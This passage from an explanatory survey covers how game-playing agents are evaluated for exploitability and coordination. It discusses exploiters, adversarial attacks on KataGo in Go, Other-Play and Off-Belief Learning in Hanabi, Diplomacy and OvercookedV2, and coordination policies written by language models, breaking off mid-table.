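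For games without a hand-made method like local best response, a tester can freeze the agent's policy and use reinforcement learning to train a second agent, the exploiter, to beat it. Timbers and colleagues gave their exploiter an AlphaZero-style search and access to the frozen policy, so that it could calculate what the other player was likely to hold. In Leduc poker, the exploiter reached 93% of the A2C agent's true NashConv. Against simple no-limit hold'em strategies, neither method was always better. The learned exploiter found 99% of the possible winnings against random play, while local best response found 65%. Against a player who always calls, the exploiter found 69% and local best response found 99%, because local best response assumes that the other player will always call.

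Training an exploiter takes a lot of computation. Training one for Leduc poker took 150 seconds, about five million times as long as calculating the worst case exactly. For chess and Go, Timbers and colleagues used 68 of Google's specialised AI chips for a day.

Their chess result shows how little a failed search can mean. The exploiter learned to beat an AlphaZero-style agent that had trained for 50,000 steps, but not versions that had trained for 100,000 or more. Yet even with search, the trained agent couldn't beat the engine Stockfish above level 5, so it was far from perfect. Timbers and colleagues think the exploiter got stuck because it never won a game by chance and so had no reward to learn from. An agent can thus pass this test by being good enough to deny a beginner its first win. (In Go, the same method did find a way to beat a strong agent.)

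The same doubt applies to improvement during training. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), exploiters of a Liar's Poker agent won about 1.0 per round when the agent had trained for 10,000 steps, and less and less as its training went on. The agent probably became more robust, but it may also have become harder for that kind of exploiter to learn against.

The best response to an agent wins at least as much as any exploiter does, so one exploiter that wins reliably is enough to show that the agent can be exploited. An exploiter's failure can be interpreted only alongside the effort behind it: how long the exploiter trained, how many attempts the tester made, where the exploiter started from and whether it could see the agent's policy. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) gives a workable example. It trains three exploiters by different methods, each on 50,000 practice runs, and reports the best result of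 the three as "estimated exploitability".

### An agent can be strong, adaptable and easy to beat

Exploitability is a poor measure of general strength. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess agent that loses to one clever line of play with an agent that always resigns. A best response beats both every time, so both are maximally exploitable. The researchers suggest also recording how much training an exploiter needs, which would distinguish the two agents.

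*VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) measures three things separately in Pokémon's official tournament format, where each player brings a team of six creatures and the right tactics depend heavily on both teams. *Performance* is how well an agent does with teams it trained on, and *generalisation* is how well it does with teams it has never seen. *Exploitability* is the highest win rate that an opponent trained specifically against the agent can reach.

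One experiment compared the top-rated agents from four groups, which had trained on 1, 3, 10 and 30 teams. With the one team that all four had trained on, the 1-team agent beat the 30-team agent in 92 games out of 100. With four unfamiliar teams, the 30-team agent beat the 1-team agent 67 to 33. Training on more teams therefore reduced performance with the familiar team but improved generalisation up to a point, since the 10-team agent beat the 30-team agent 55 to 45 with the unfamiliar teams.

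After 3 million training steps, exploiters beat all four agents about 100% of the time, so exploitability did not distinguish them. Angliss and colleagues started the exploiters from a policy that imitated human players, because an exploiter that starts from random play can struggle to win its first games. The chess exploiter may have failed for the same reason.

The 1-team agent won all five games against an intermediate human player, two of five against an advanced one, and some against an expert who had qualified for the world championships. But strong players who kept playing it also found weaknesses and learned to beat it.

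The ratings that picked out these agents have a weakness of their own. Among the agents trained on one team, A beat B 83–17, B beat C 83–17, and C beat A 62–38. Results like these are *non-transitive*, and no single rating per agent can reproduce them. (A, B and C learned, respectively, from scratch against their own past versions, from human games and then against their past versions, and from scratch against a weighted mix of past opponents.)

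### How exploitable is an agent trained by self-play?

Many researchers expected self-play to produce very exploitable agents, at least in games with hidden information or simultaneous moves. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if the current policy leans towards rock, a learner trained against it shifts towards paper, then scissors, then back to rock. The average policy over a cycle may be close to an equilibrium, but the developer keeps the latest policy, which is exploitable at every point of the cycle. Savcı's 1.999 comes from plain self-play of this kind.

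Researchers therefore built more elaborate methods, some of which repeatedly train best responses to a mixture of earlier policies. In a paper at ICLR 2026, Rudolph and colleagues compared four methods designed for such games with three ordinary learning algorithms in self-play. For each method and algorithm, they tried 50 combinations of settings in each of the five games, then ran the best five combinations ten more times each, for 7,000 runs in all. They measured exploitability exactly. None of the four specialized methods outperformed the ordinary algorithms, and most did much worse.

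The ordinary algorithms' performance depended heavily on their settings. They did best with a reward for randomness (an *entropy bonus*) of between 0.05 and 0.2, while the default in popular software is between 0 and 0.01. If the bonus is too small, a policy becomes more predictable, which an opponent can exploit in a game of hidden information. Self-play may have done poorly in earlier studies because they ran it with defaults meant for single-player tasks.

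This is good evidence for self-play as a training method, and better evidence than any number of even scores between copies. Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge its limits: four of the five games are closely related, they tested only one version of each rival approach, and every run stopped at 10 million steps. Agents with low exploitability can also still be exploited. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, where players can't see each other's moves, one of the three ordinary algorithms had an exploitability of about 0.14, on a scale where 1 means losing every game. Seven methods that store a separate strategy for every situation ranged from about 0.0004 to about 0.10. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has since reported a self-play method with over 15% lower exploitability than its competitors in games of moderate size. For its largest games, the paper uses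 head-to-head matches instead of measuring exploitability.

Savcı tested plain self-play in board games where both players see everything. One network trained for 1,000 rounds by playing both sides, and a new exploiter then trained against it for 400 rounds. The exploiter won 79% of its games in Connect Four but 25% in Animal Shogi, a small relative of Japanese chess on a 3×4 board.

Savcı's explanation is that training settles down in Animal Shogi but cycles in Connect Four. The exploiter's win rate in Animal Shogi fell steadily during self-play, from 52% to 35% to 28%. In Connect Four it fell only from 90% to 82%. To damp the cycling, Savcı pulls the policy towards its own running average. This cut the exploiter's win rate in Connect Four from 79% to 43%. In Animal Shogi, where there was apparently no cycling to damp, it raised the exploiter's win rate from 25% to 43%, and the undamped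 agent beat the damped one 59% to 40%.

The remedy helped in one game and hurt in the other, which fits the explanation well. But a flat curve alone doesn't show cycling, because an agent that is barely learning also produces one. Savcı interprets the Hex results this way, where every method stayed about 90% exploitable even after ten times as much training. Training settled in only one of the four board games, so it is hard to predict which games it will settle in. The 25% in Animal Shogi is what a short search found, not the agent's worst case.

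### More than two players

The case for self-play rests on a theorem about two-player zero-sum games. In these games, a policy that is part of a Nash equilibrium guarantees at least the value of the game against every opponent, including opponents unlike any in its training. The guarantee does not hold with three or more players, even if the payoffs add up to zero.

*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) shows this with a game for three players, here called Ann, Bob and Cat. Ann either relaxes or defends. Bob attacks either Ann or Cat, and Cat attacks either Ann or Bob. A successful attacker takes β points from the victim. Attacks on Ann fail if she defends, and if Bob and Cat attack each other, the attacks cancel.

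Suppose Ann relaxes while Bob and Cat attack each other. Everyone scores zero, and nobody can gain by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium and its NashConv is zero. For example, if Bob attacked Ann instead, he would win β from her but lose β to Cat, whose attack he would no longer block. But if Bob and Cat both attacked Ann, she would lose 2β. MacQueen and Wright call this possible loss the *vulnerability* of Ann's policy, which is her score in the equilibrium minus her score when the others play whatever is worst for her.

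NashConv misses vulnerability because it lets only one player change at a time. *Mean-Field Diffuser*, for example, measures exploitability by training one deviating agent in a crowd of copies of the policy under test. This shows how much a lone defector can gain, but not what happens to one copy when several of the others behave differently.

In self-play with several players, the learners' choices can also become coordinated through their shared training history, much as a traffic light coordinates drivers. A policy that did well in that coordinated group may do badly with agents trained separately.

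Even so, programs based on self-play have beaten professionals at poker with more than two players. MacQueen and Wright prove that self-play remains safe in multiplayer games that meet two conditions. The first is that the game nearly breaks down into separate zero-sum contests between pairs of players. The second is that an equilibrium of the whole game is also close to an equilibrium in each of those contests. Ann's game meets the first condition but not the second, since Bob and Cat would each gain by attacking her if their contest with each other didn't hold them back. In experiments on Leduc poker, MacQueen and Wright found that the strategies self-play produces come close to meeting both conditions, which may be why it works so well in multiplayer poker.

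## Why could superhuman Go programs be beaten by weak opponents?

An *adversarial policy* is an agent trained only to beat one particular victim. Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced this kind of attack in 2020, against victims trained by self-play in zero-sum games between simulated humanoid robots. The attacker could often win just by provoking small changes in a victim's actions. But those victims played below human level, so they may have lost only because they weren't very good. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) by attacking KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which plays far above human level. Their attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo, though it lost to most amateurs.

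### Self-play with tree search

KataGo's neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search guided by these outputs tries the likelier moves on an internal board, has the network assess the resulting positions, and follows the promising lines further. Each step of the search is a *visit*, and more visits per move make the program stronger. KataGo trains by much the same self-play loop as AlphaGo Zero.

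David Wu, KataGo's developer, explains the name in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (2026). A *kata* is a karate exercise practised without an opponent, and KataGo's only opponent in self-play is itself.

### Training an attacker against a frozen victim

Wang and colleagues froze KataGo's network and trained a much smaller network to beat it. They adapted KataGo's training method in two ways. The attacker learns only from its own moves, so that it learns to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Its search uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it can find moves that would fail against a sensible opponent but work against KataGo.

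The attacker started from random play. To let it win some early games, Wang and colleagues first set it against an early, weak version of KataGo and switched to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough. Once the attacker could beat the latest version, they increased KataGo's search.

The attack required what the researchers call *gray-box* access. They could run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, but they didn't use its internal weights. Anyone with a copy of the program has at least this much access. During a game, the attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

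The first attacker that Wang and colleagues trained won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while it was behind under the computer scoring rules it had trained with. The attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. When Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing while the result was still open, the attacker lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it exploited a more serious weakness.

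The new attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the strongest KataGo network of 2022 when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, enough to make it far stronger than the best human players. When KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on a fast home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. The attacker used 600 visits per move.

### The ring that KataGo rates as safe

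In Go, players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19×19 grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called *eyes*, can't be captured because the opponent can't fill both at once.

The attacker builds a small group where KataGo is likely to surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, which the attacker then surrounds from outside. KataGo can usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside, and has many turns to do so, but it plays elsewhere because its network rates the ring as safe. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses just one move before the attacker captures the ring, a capture that decides the game.

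Wu thinks the network relies on patterns that are right for ordinary groups. For example, Go players usually treat an eye as false if the opponent holds two or more of the four points diagonal to it, but this rule can fail when a group loops back on itself to form a ring. Rings are very rare in KataGo's training games, so the network extrapolates from ordinary groups and misjudges rings. People also find rings confusing at first, but most understand them after a few examples.

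### Beating the champion and losing to amateurs

The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and ordinary amateurs beat the attacker, so the results are non-transitive. Some researchers had argued that such cycles become less common in real games as skill increases, so a program at KataGo's level should mostly beat weaker players. The attacker would rank above the world champion if judged by its games against KataGo, but below club players if judged by its other games.

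People can learn the trick too. A Go expert on Wang's team studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Other players have used ring attacks to beat leading programs including ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt.

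### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of removing the weakness and trained new attackers against each defended program. The last column of the table gives the attacker's training computation as a percentage of its victim's. A copy of the victim would score 50% against it using 100% of the training computation, so an attack is informative if it scores higher with much less computation.

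| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, undefended | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on attack positions | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Same | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on attack positions | New ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
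| Same | Same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth attacker of the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Same | Same | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Same | Attacker from outside the series | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| New program with a transformer network | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The attackers' compute includes the training of any earlier attacker they started from. (Wang and colleagues put the original attacker's share at 14%, because they had a lower estimate of KataGo's training cost.)

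In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions where a ring attack was under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo at just 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the patched networks, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still using a ring attack.

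Tseng and colleagues repeated this against later networks. Starting from the attacker that had won 47% of its games, they trained one that won 75% against the May 2024 network. The additional training took 293 days on a single V100 graphics processor, less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo. The defence made attacks harder when KataGo used a lot of search, but it didn't stop them.

KataGo is also vulnerable to the *gift attack*, in which it gives away two stones for no benefit. It then needs to capture a stone back, but the rules forbid that move because it would repeat an earlier board position, so one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. This happens even though KataGo trained with this rule and its network receives a signal marking the moves the rule makes illegal.

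If patching one attack leaves others open, a developer can keep patching until attackers find no new ones. Tseng and colleagues tried this for nine rounds, alternating between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. In the defence phases, 18% of KataGo's games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play. With at least a modest amount of search, each new KataGo soon beat the previous attacker over 95% of the time, and the final one also beat all the earlier attackers. KataGo lost some strength in ordinary play, however. At equal search, the 2022 network it had started from beat the final version in 66% of games.

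The ninth attacker, which trained against this final KataGo, still won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker that had no access to the intermediate versions. It started from an early stage of the original attacker, before the use of rings had emerged. It still learned a ring attack and won 81% of its games at 512 visits.

Learning to beat earlier attackers did little to protect KataGo from new ones, because an attacker stops exploring once it finds a version of the attack that works. Each round therefore gave KataGo many examples of one kind of ring and few of any other. Rings differ in their size and position, in the stones inside them and in how many empty points each group has left. Wu describes a combinatorial explosion of such details in Go's capturing races. To a person these are minor variations, and an amateur can defend against all of them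 by capturing the group inside. KataGo's network learned the variations it had encountered without learning what they have in common. The final program's results against its earlier attackers would look excellent but would be of little use in predicting how it would do against the next one.

The defence had some effect. At 4,096 visits, the attacker from outside the series levelled off at a 4% win rate, whereas the original attacker had quickly progressed from beating the 2022 KataGo at low search to beating it at high search. More rounds might work better, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

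KataGo and the other vulnerable programs used convolutional networks, which process the board through small local windows. A ring of stones can stretch across much of the board, so Wu and others suspected that this design caused the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program from scratch with a vision transformer, in which every point on the board can directly influence every other. It won two of three games against professionals, and *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, calls it "just shy of superhuman" at 32,768 visits.

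An adapted version of the original attacker won 78% of its games against this transformer program at twice that search. Judged by the computation it needed, this is the weakest of the attacks. The original attacker had already used about four times as much computation as the transformer program, and adapting it took another 73%. The better evidence is that the original attacker, which hadn't been trained against the transformer program, won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 visits. An attacker that loses to amateurs shouldn't beat a program of that strength at all, so the weakness was probably there before anyone trained against it. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution isn't the cause, but say a much deeper transformer might not have the problem.

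### Is self-play the cause?

Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play because programs from several developers share the weakness, it persists when the architecture changes, and self-play training is the obvious thing the programs still have in common. They suggest that an opponent "identical in strength and reasoning process" discourages exploration, so the network can settle on a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails badly on rings. They also leave open a broader explanation, that the weakness comes from deep learning in general.

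Self-play could hide the mistake in two ways that are easy to confuse. Copies may fail to punish the mistake because they share it, or they may hardly ever reach a position where it matters. KataGo's repair is evidence for the second explanation, because self-play could evidently correct the mistake once games started in the middle of a ring attack. Wu reports that after this training, KataGo correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong.

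Wu had encountered a similar gap in 2019, with a famous Go problem that all modern bots got wrong. He wrote in Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* that ordinary self-play had made the bots "very, very good at ordinary games", so he tried training KataGo on that one problem.

But games between strong humans rarely contain rings either, so training without self-play can leave the same gap. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, a 2025 paper from Taiwan's Academia Sinica by Ju, Wu and colleagues, describes two 19×19 Go networks trained on a million human games without self-play. Each network played 720 games against the original attacker, starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The purely convolutional network lost 70% of its games, and the one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers lost 24%.

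The 70% counts against self-play as the only cause, since a network that had never played itself had the weakness too. The drop to 24% suggests that architecture matters more than Tseng and colleagues concluded. Neither result is decisive, because these were small networks, much weaker than the full KataGo, and the games began with the attack well advanced. Ju and colleagues also didn't train a new attacker against the mixed network, and KataGo's first patch had looked even better before a new attacker was trained against it.

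The evidence fits the more modest claim that these networks misjudge situations that are rare in their training games, and that self-play makes some situations very rare because neither copy has a reason to seek them out. None of the three defences shows what would happen without self-play, which supplied 82% of the games in the defence phases of the nine rounds and all of the transformer program's training. A direct test would train a Go program of similar strength by another method, such as play against a varied population or the equilibrium-seeking algorithm that DeepMind used for Stratego, and attack it with the same budget. Tseng and colleagues call both methods promising remedies but didn't try them.

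### What a sceptic may reply

A sceptic can object that the attackers had unrealistic advantages. They could query KataGo's network as often as they liked and play against it for months of computing time, while it learned nothing from its defeats. This access accounts for much of the win rate. The original attacker won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had trained against. A victim that kept learning during the attack might also be harder to beat, and Tseng and colleagues suggest this as a defence.

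But using the weakness requires much less access than finding it. Wang's colleague beat the bot on the public server under the same conditions as any other player, and people have used the same idea to beat FineArt, whose code is secret. So an attacker can develop an attack on an open program and use it against a closed one. Assuming a frozen victim is also realistic for any program that its developer releases and leaves unchanged.

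The other objection is that the weakness is narrow. Every program must have some weak spots in a game as complex as Go, and rings almost never come up unless someone builds one deliberately. KataGo is still extremely strong in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in July 2026, but he had a two-stone head start and five hours on his clock, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. An article in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), put his chance of winning the deciding game at 99% when it began.

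The passing trick and the gift attack depend on unusual details of the rules and work much less well when KataGo searches more, so the sceptic is right about those two. The ring attack is harder to dismiss because it works even against very deep search. Rings are rare in normal games, but that is little protection because the opponent can choose to build one. The weakness is surprising because even an amateur can see the danger that KataGo misses.

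### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates don't describe the current program. In the interview Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu said that adding examples by hand "mostly works okay", but that nobody knows how to make a network reliably robust to rings. He expects that, with enough combinations of details, some large ring will still fool the network.

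KataGo's training site, which still describes the program as trained by self-play, announced a new and very strong large network in April 2026. By August, the project had also released transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports significantly stronger analysis with the same number of search steps and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. Nobody appears to have published a ring attack on these networks. Ju and colleagues' results give some reason to expect fewer mistakes against the old attacker, but a retrained attacker beat the 2024 transformer program.

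## Why do agents that coordinate well with themselves fail with strangers?

Partners in a cooperative game want the agent to do well, unlike the attackers in the Go experiments, who were trying to make KataGo lose. Yet an unfamiliar partner can ruin the agent's score without either of them playing badly. The usual cause is a convention that the partner doesn't share, like the corridor robots' choice of side. Self-play training produces many such conventions.

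### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to a game with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever without communicating. If they pull the same lever, they receive its reward, and otherwise they receive nothing. The reward is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. The levers have no names or order, so nothing distinguishes the nine from one another.

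An agent that trains with a copy of itself settles on one of the nine levers worth 1.0 and scores 1.0. Chance determines which one. If the untrained agent happens to pull one of these levers slightly more often than the rest, so does its copy, and that lever yields a slightly higher average reward. The agent then pulls it more, and soon pulls nothing else. Agents from separate training runs settle on their levers independently, so two of them match one time in nine and average about 0.11.

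The 0.9 lever is the only one that two strangers can both pick out from the description of the game. A player who chooses it scores 0.9 with anyone who reasons the same way, but 0 with a partner who chooses a 1.0 lever. When players are paired with copies of themselves, this choice ranks last of the ten, because each of the other nine scores 1.0.

### Measuring the gap

Hu and colleagues call this kind of task *zero-shot coordination*. Designers may agree beforehand on a training method, but not on what their agents will do. They train their agents separately, and the agents have to cooperate the first time they meet.

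The usual test runs one training program several times with different *seeds*. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, so each run begins with different network weights and goes through different games. Let J(i, j) be the average score when the agent from run *i* takes the first seat and the agent from run *j* takes the second. For S runs, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define two averages:

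self-play score = (1/S) · Σ J(i, i)

cross-play score = 1/(S(S − 1)) · Σ J(i, j), over all pairs with i ≠ j

The self-play score is the average of the diagonal entries of the payoff matrix, and the cross-play score is the average of the other entries. The self-play score is a test result, so agents trained by any method have one. The gap is the self-play score minus the cross-play score. For self-play training in the lever game, it is 1.0 − 0.11 = 0.89. A small gap does not mean that agents coordinate well, because players who pull levers at random have no gap but score only about 0.1 with any partner.

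### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues' remedy, *Other-Play*, changes self-play training so that the copy behaves more like a stranger:

1. The designer lists the game's symmetries, meaning the relabellings that leave its rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, these are all the ways of shuffling the nine 1.0 levers.
2. Before each training game, the program draws a random relabelling for each player separately.
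3. Each player observes and acts in its own relabelled version of the game.
4. The agent learns from the score as in ordinary self-play.

Ordinary self-play maximises J(π¹, π²), where π¹ and π² are the policies for the two seats, while Other-Play maximises the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all relabellings φ.

Suppose the agent always pulls lever 3. Its partner's lever 3 is now equally likely to be any of the nine, so the agent averages 0.11 during training too. Relabelling never moves the 0.9 lever, so the agent scores 0.9 by choosing it and learns to do so.

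Hu and colleagues tested the method in Hanabi, a card game that researchers have long used to study cooperation. The players build a stack from 1 to 5 in each of five colours, for a maximum of 25 points. They see each other's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a limited supply of hints to point out every card of one colour or number in a partner's hand. Three wrong plays end the game. The game's symmetries are the ways of swapping colours.

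The team trained twelve agents with each of four methods. All four build on SAD, a strong self-play program at the time. Two add a training task in which the agent predicts whether each of its cards is safe to play or discard.

| Method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

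The four self-play scores are within 0.16 points of each other, while the cross-play scores differ by almost 20 points. One SAD agent hints at a particular colour to make its partner discard the first card, but an agent from another run takes the same hint as an instruction to play its second card.

Other-Play removes only conventions that treat equivalent things differently. One Other-Play agent still learned that a hint of any colour means "play your fifth card", because swapping colours doesn't change that rule. The designer also has to know in advance which things are equivalent.

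Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with an earlier self-play bot. With the Other-Play agent, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all three lives in 45% of games. With the self-play bot, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85% of games. The self-play bot was less brittle than the SAD agents in the table. It scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their seed, but this good cross-play score did not guarantee that it would work with people.

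### Off-Belief Learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) addresses how agents interpret each other's moves. It distinguishes two things a player can learn from a hint. If a partner points out a green card, the player learns that the card is green, whatever the partner's habits. This is *grounded* information. If the two have agreed to mention colours only for playable cards, the player can also infer that the card is playable. That inference fails with a partner who never made the agreement.

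Off-Belief Learning trains an agent to use only the grounded information, by making one assumption about the past and another about the future:

1. Start from a policy π₀ that plays at random.
2. Interpret every past move as if π₀ had made it. A random player is as likely to point out a useless green card as a playable one, so the hint shows only that the card is green.
3. Choose the action with the best expected score, assuming that everyone follows the new policy π₁ from now on.
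4. To go further, put π₁ in the place of π₀ and train again, which gives level 2, then level 3, and so on.

The second assumption matters because an agent that expected future play to be random would have no reason to give hints, since a random partner wouldn't use them. In Hanabi, a separate network learns to predict the player's hidden cards, assuming π₀ made all the moves so far. At each turn, the program samples a hand from that prediction, simulates the agent's action and the partner's reply with that hand, and trains the agent on the result.

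Hu and colleagues prove that a given π₀ and a fixed amount of randomness in action choice determine exactly one π₁. Separate training runs should therefore arrive at the same policy, which self-play doesn't ensure.

In a toy game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which, for +10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a lamp without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal. Either player can also end the game for a small reward. Self-play agents use the lamp and score 10 with themselves. But "on" means cat in some runs and dog in others, so pairs from different runs score +10 about half the time and −10 otherwise. Off-Belief agents at level 1 remove the barrier and score 5 with themselves and with each other. As in the lever game, testing agents only with copies of themselves favours the policy that fails with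 strangers.

In Hanabi, the team also tested each method with Clone Bot, a network that imitates people's online games:

| Method | Self-play score | Cross-play score | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1, which uses no conventions, has the lowest self-play score of the four but does better than Other-Play when paired with Clone Bot. The higher levels recover the lost points by also assuming that partners tend to share useful facts.

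Training that produces the same policy every time can still produce a poor one, as in the lever game. Off-Belief Learning requires players to take turns, so suppose one player chooses first, in secret. The second player assumes that the first pulled a lever at random, and so expects 0.1 from each 1.0 lever and 0.09 from the 0.9 lever. It therefore picks at random among the nine 1.0 levers, and the first player, expecting this, does the same. Every training run gives this policy, so agents score the same with strangers as with copies of themselves, but that score is only 0.11.

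### Self-play and human-like play in Diplomacy

Conventions can also matter in competitive games with more than two players. In Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18 of the 34 supply centres. Everyone moves at the same time, and a player's units can support another player's units as well as their own side's. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to infer each other's intentions from their moves.

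*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained entirely by self-play, without human games. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but its success in the seven-player game depended on who else was playing. An agent that had learned from human games did extremely badly when it played with six copies of DORA, but DORA also underperformed when it played alone with six such agents.

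The two-player result suggests that the training method was sound. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play in the seven-player game may settle on an equilibrium incompatible with human play. With more than two players, as in Ann's game, an equilibrium policy can do badly when the others don't follow the same equilibrium.

An earlier agent had the same problem as DORA. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) cites a 2019 experiment by Paquette and others in which self-play training made an agent stronger among other self-play agents but weaker among agents that imitated people. To address this, the 2022 paper penalises its agent during training for moving too far from human play.

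### Clashing conventions or unfamiliar situations?

Agents can score poorly in cross-play even when their conventions don't clash. In Overcooked, for years one of the most popular tests of coordination, two cooks share a small kitchen and score by delivering dishes. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) found that most failures with strangers in this game happened because the stranger led the agent into situations it had hardly met in training, much as a ring attack does to KataGo.

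They therefore built a new version, OvercookedV2, in which the recipe changes at random and the two cooks have different information about it. A correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20, so a pair that misunderstands each other can do worse than a pair that does nothing. The benchmark has six kitchen layouts, two of each of these kinds:

- In *demonstration* layouts, the cook who knows the recipe can show it by putting the right ingredient in a shared pot.
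- In *grounded* layouts, that cook can press a button that displays the recipe, which costs 5 points.
- In *test-time* layouts, the partners have to work out signals during the game from which deliveries earn points.

Gessler and colleagues trained agents on a much wider range of situations. This raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112 on the simple demonstration layout, but made no real difference on the ring-shaped grounded layout (−12 before, −16 after). Unfamiliar situations therefore explain part of the failure on the first layout and almost none of it on the second.

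### Policies written by language models

In November 2026, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues reported in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* that recent language models can write policies that largely avoid the problem. They gave each model a description of the game, a programming environment and two hours. The model wrote a policy as ordinary code, ran it in games with a copy of the same policy, and revised it based on the results. The finished program then played without help from the model. Each model did this six times, in separate sessions with differently worded instructions.

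The table gives the self-play score followed by the cross-play score for each OvercookedV2 layout. The first three rows come from Gessler and colleagues.

| Method | Demo, simple | Demo, wide | Grounded, simple | Grounded, ring | Test-time, simple | Test-time, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 172 / 36 | 195 / 40 | 154 / −55 | 164 / −12 | 145 / −81 | 194 / −30 |
| Self-play from more situations | 170 / 112 | 192 / 60 | 156 / −17 | 165 / −16 | 161 / −55 | 137 / −12 |
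| Other-Play | 149 / 47 | 162 / 62 | 122 / 4 | 121 / −9 | 121 / −3 | 175 / −11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 207 / 174 | 185 / 162 | 149 / 129 | 152 / 133 | 180 / 155 | 214 / 202 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 198 / 197 | 202 / 193 | 139 / 130 | 147 / 130 | 172 / 168 | 209 / 120 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 198 / 191 | 213 / 211 | 138 / 137 | 152 / 150 | 161 / 155 | 214 / 177 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 / 196 | 212 / 203 | 134 / 134 | 158 / 130 | 174 / 172 | 231 / 218 |

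Averaged over the six layouts, plain self-play scores 171 with copies of itself and −17 with partners from other seeds, while GPT-6 Astra's policies score 179 and 170. On the simple grounded layout, testing agents only with copies of themselves would rank plain self-play (154) above the policies from all four language models, although its cross-play score there is −55 and theirs are between 129 and 137. The language models' policies also score lower in cross-play on some layouts, with the largest drop for Claude Opus 5's policies on the wide test-time layout.

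Chirra and colleagues found the same pattern in Yokai, a cooperative game in which players look at face-down cards and move them into groups. Players must work out what a partner knows partly from how the partner moves the cards. A dash means the paper gives no result.

| Method | 9 cards, perfect memory | 9 cards, imperfect memory | 16 cards, perfect memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 7.5 / 1.6 | – | 0.0 / 0.0 |
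| Other-Play | 6.6 / 4.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | – |
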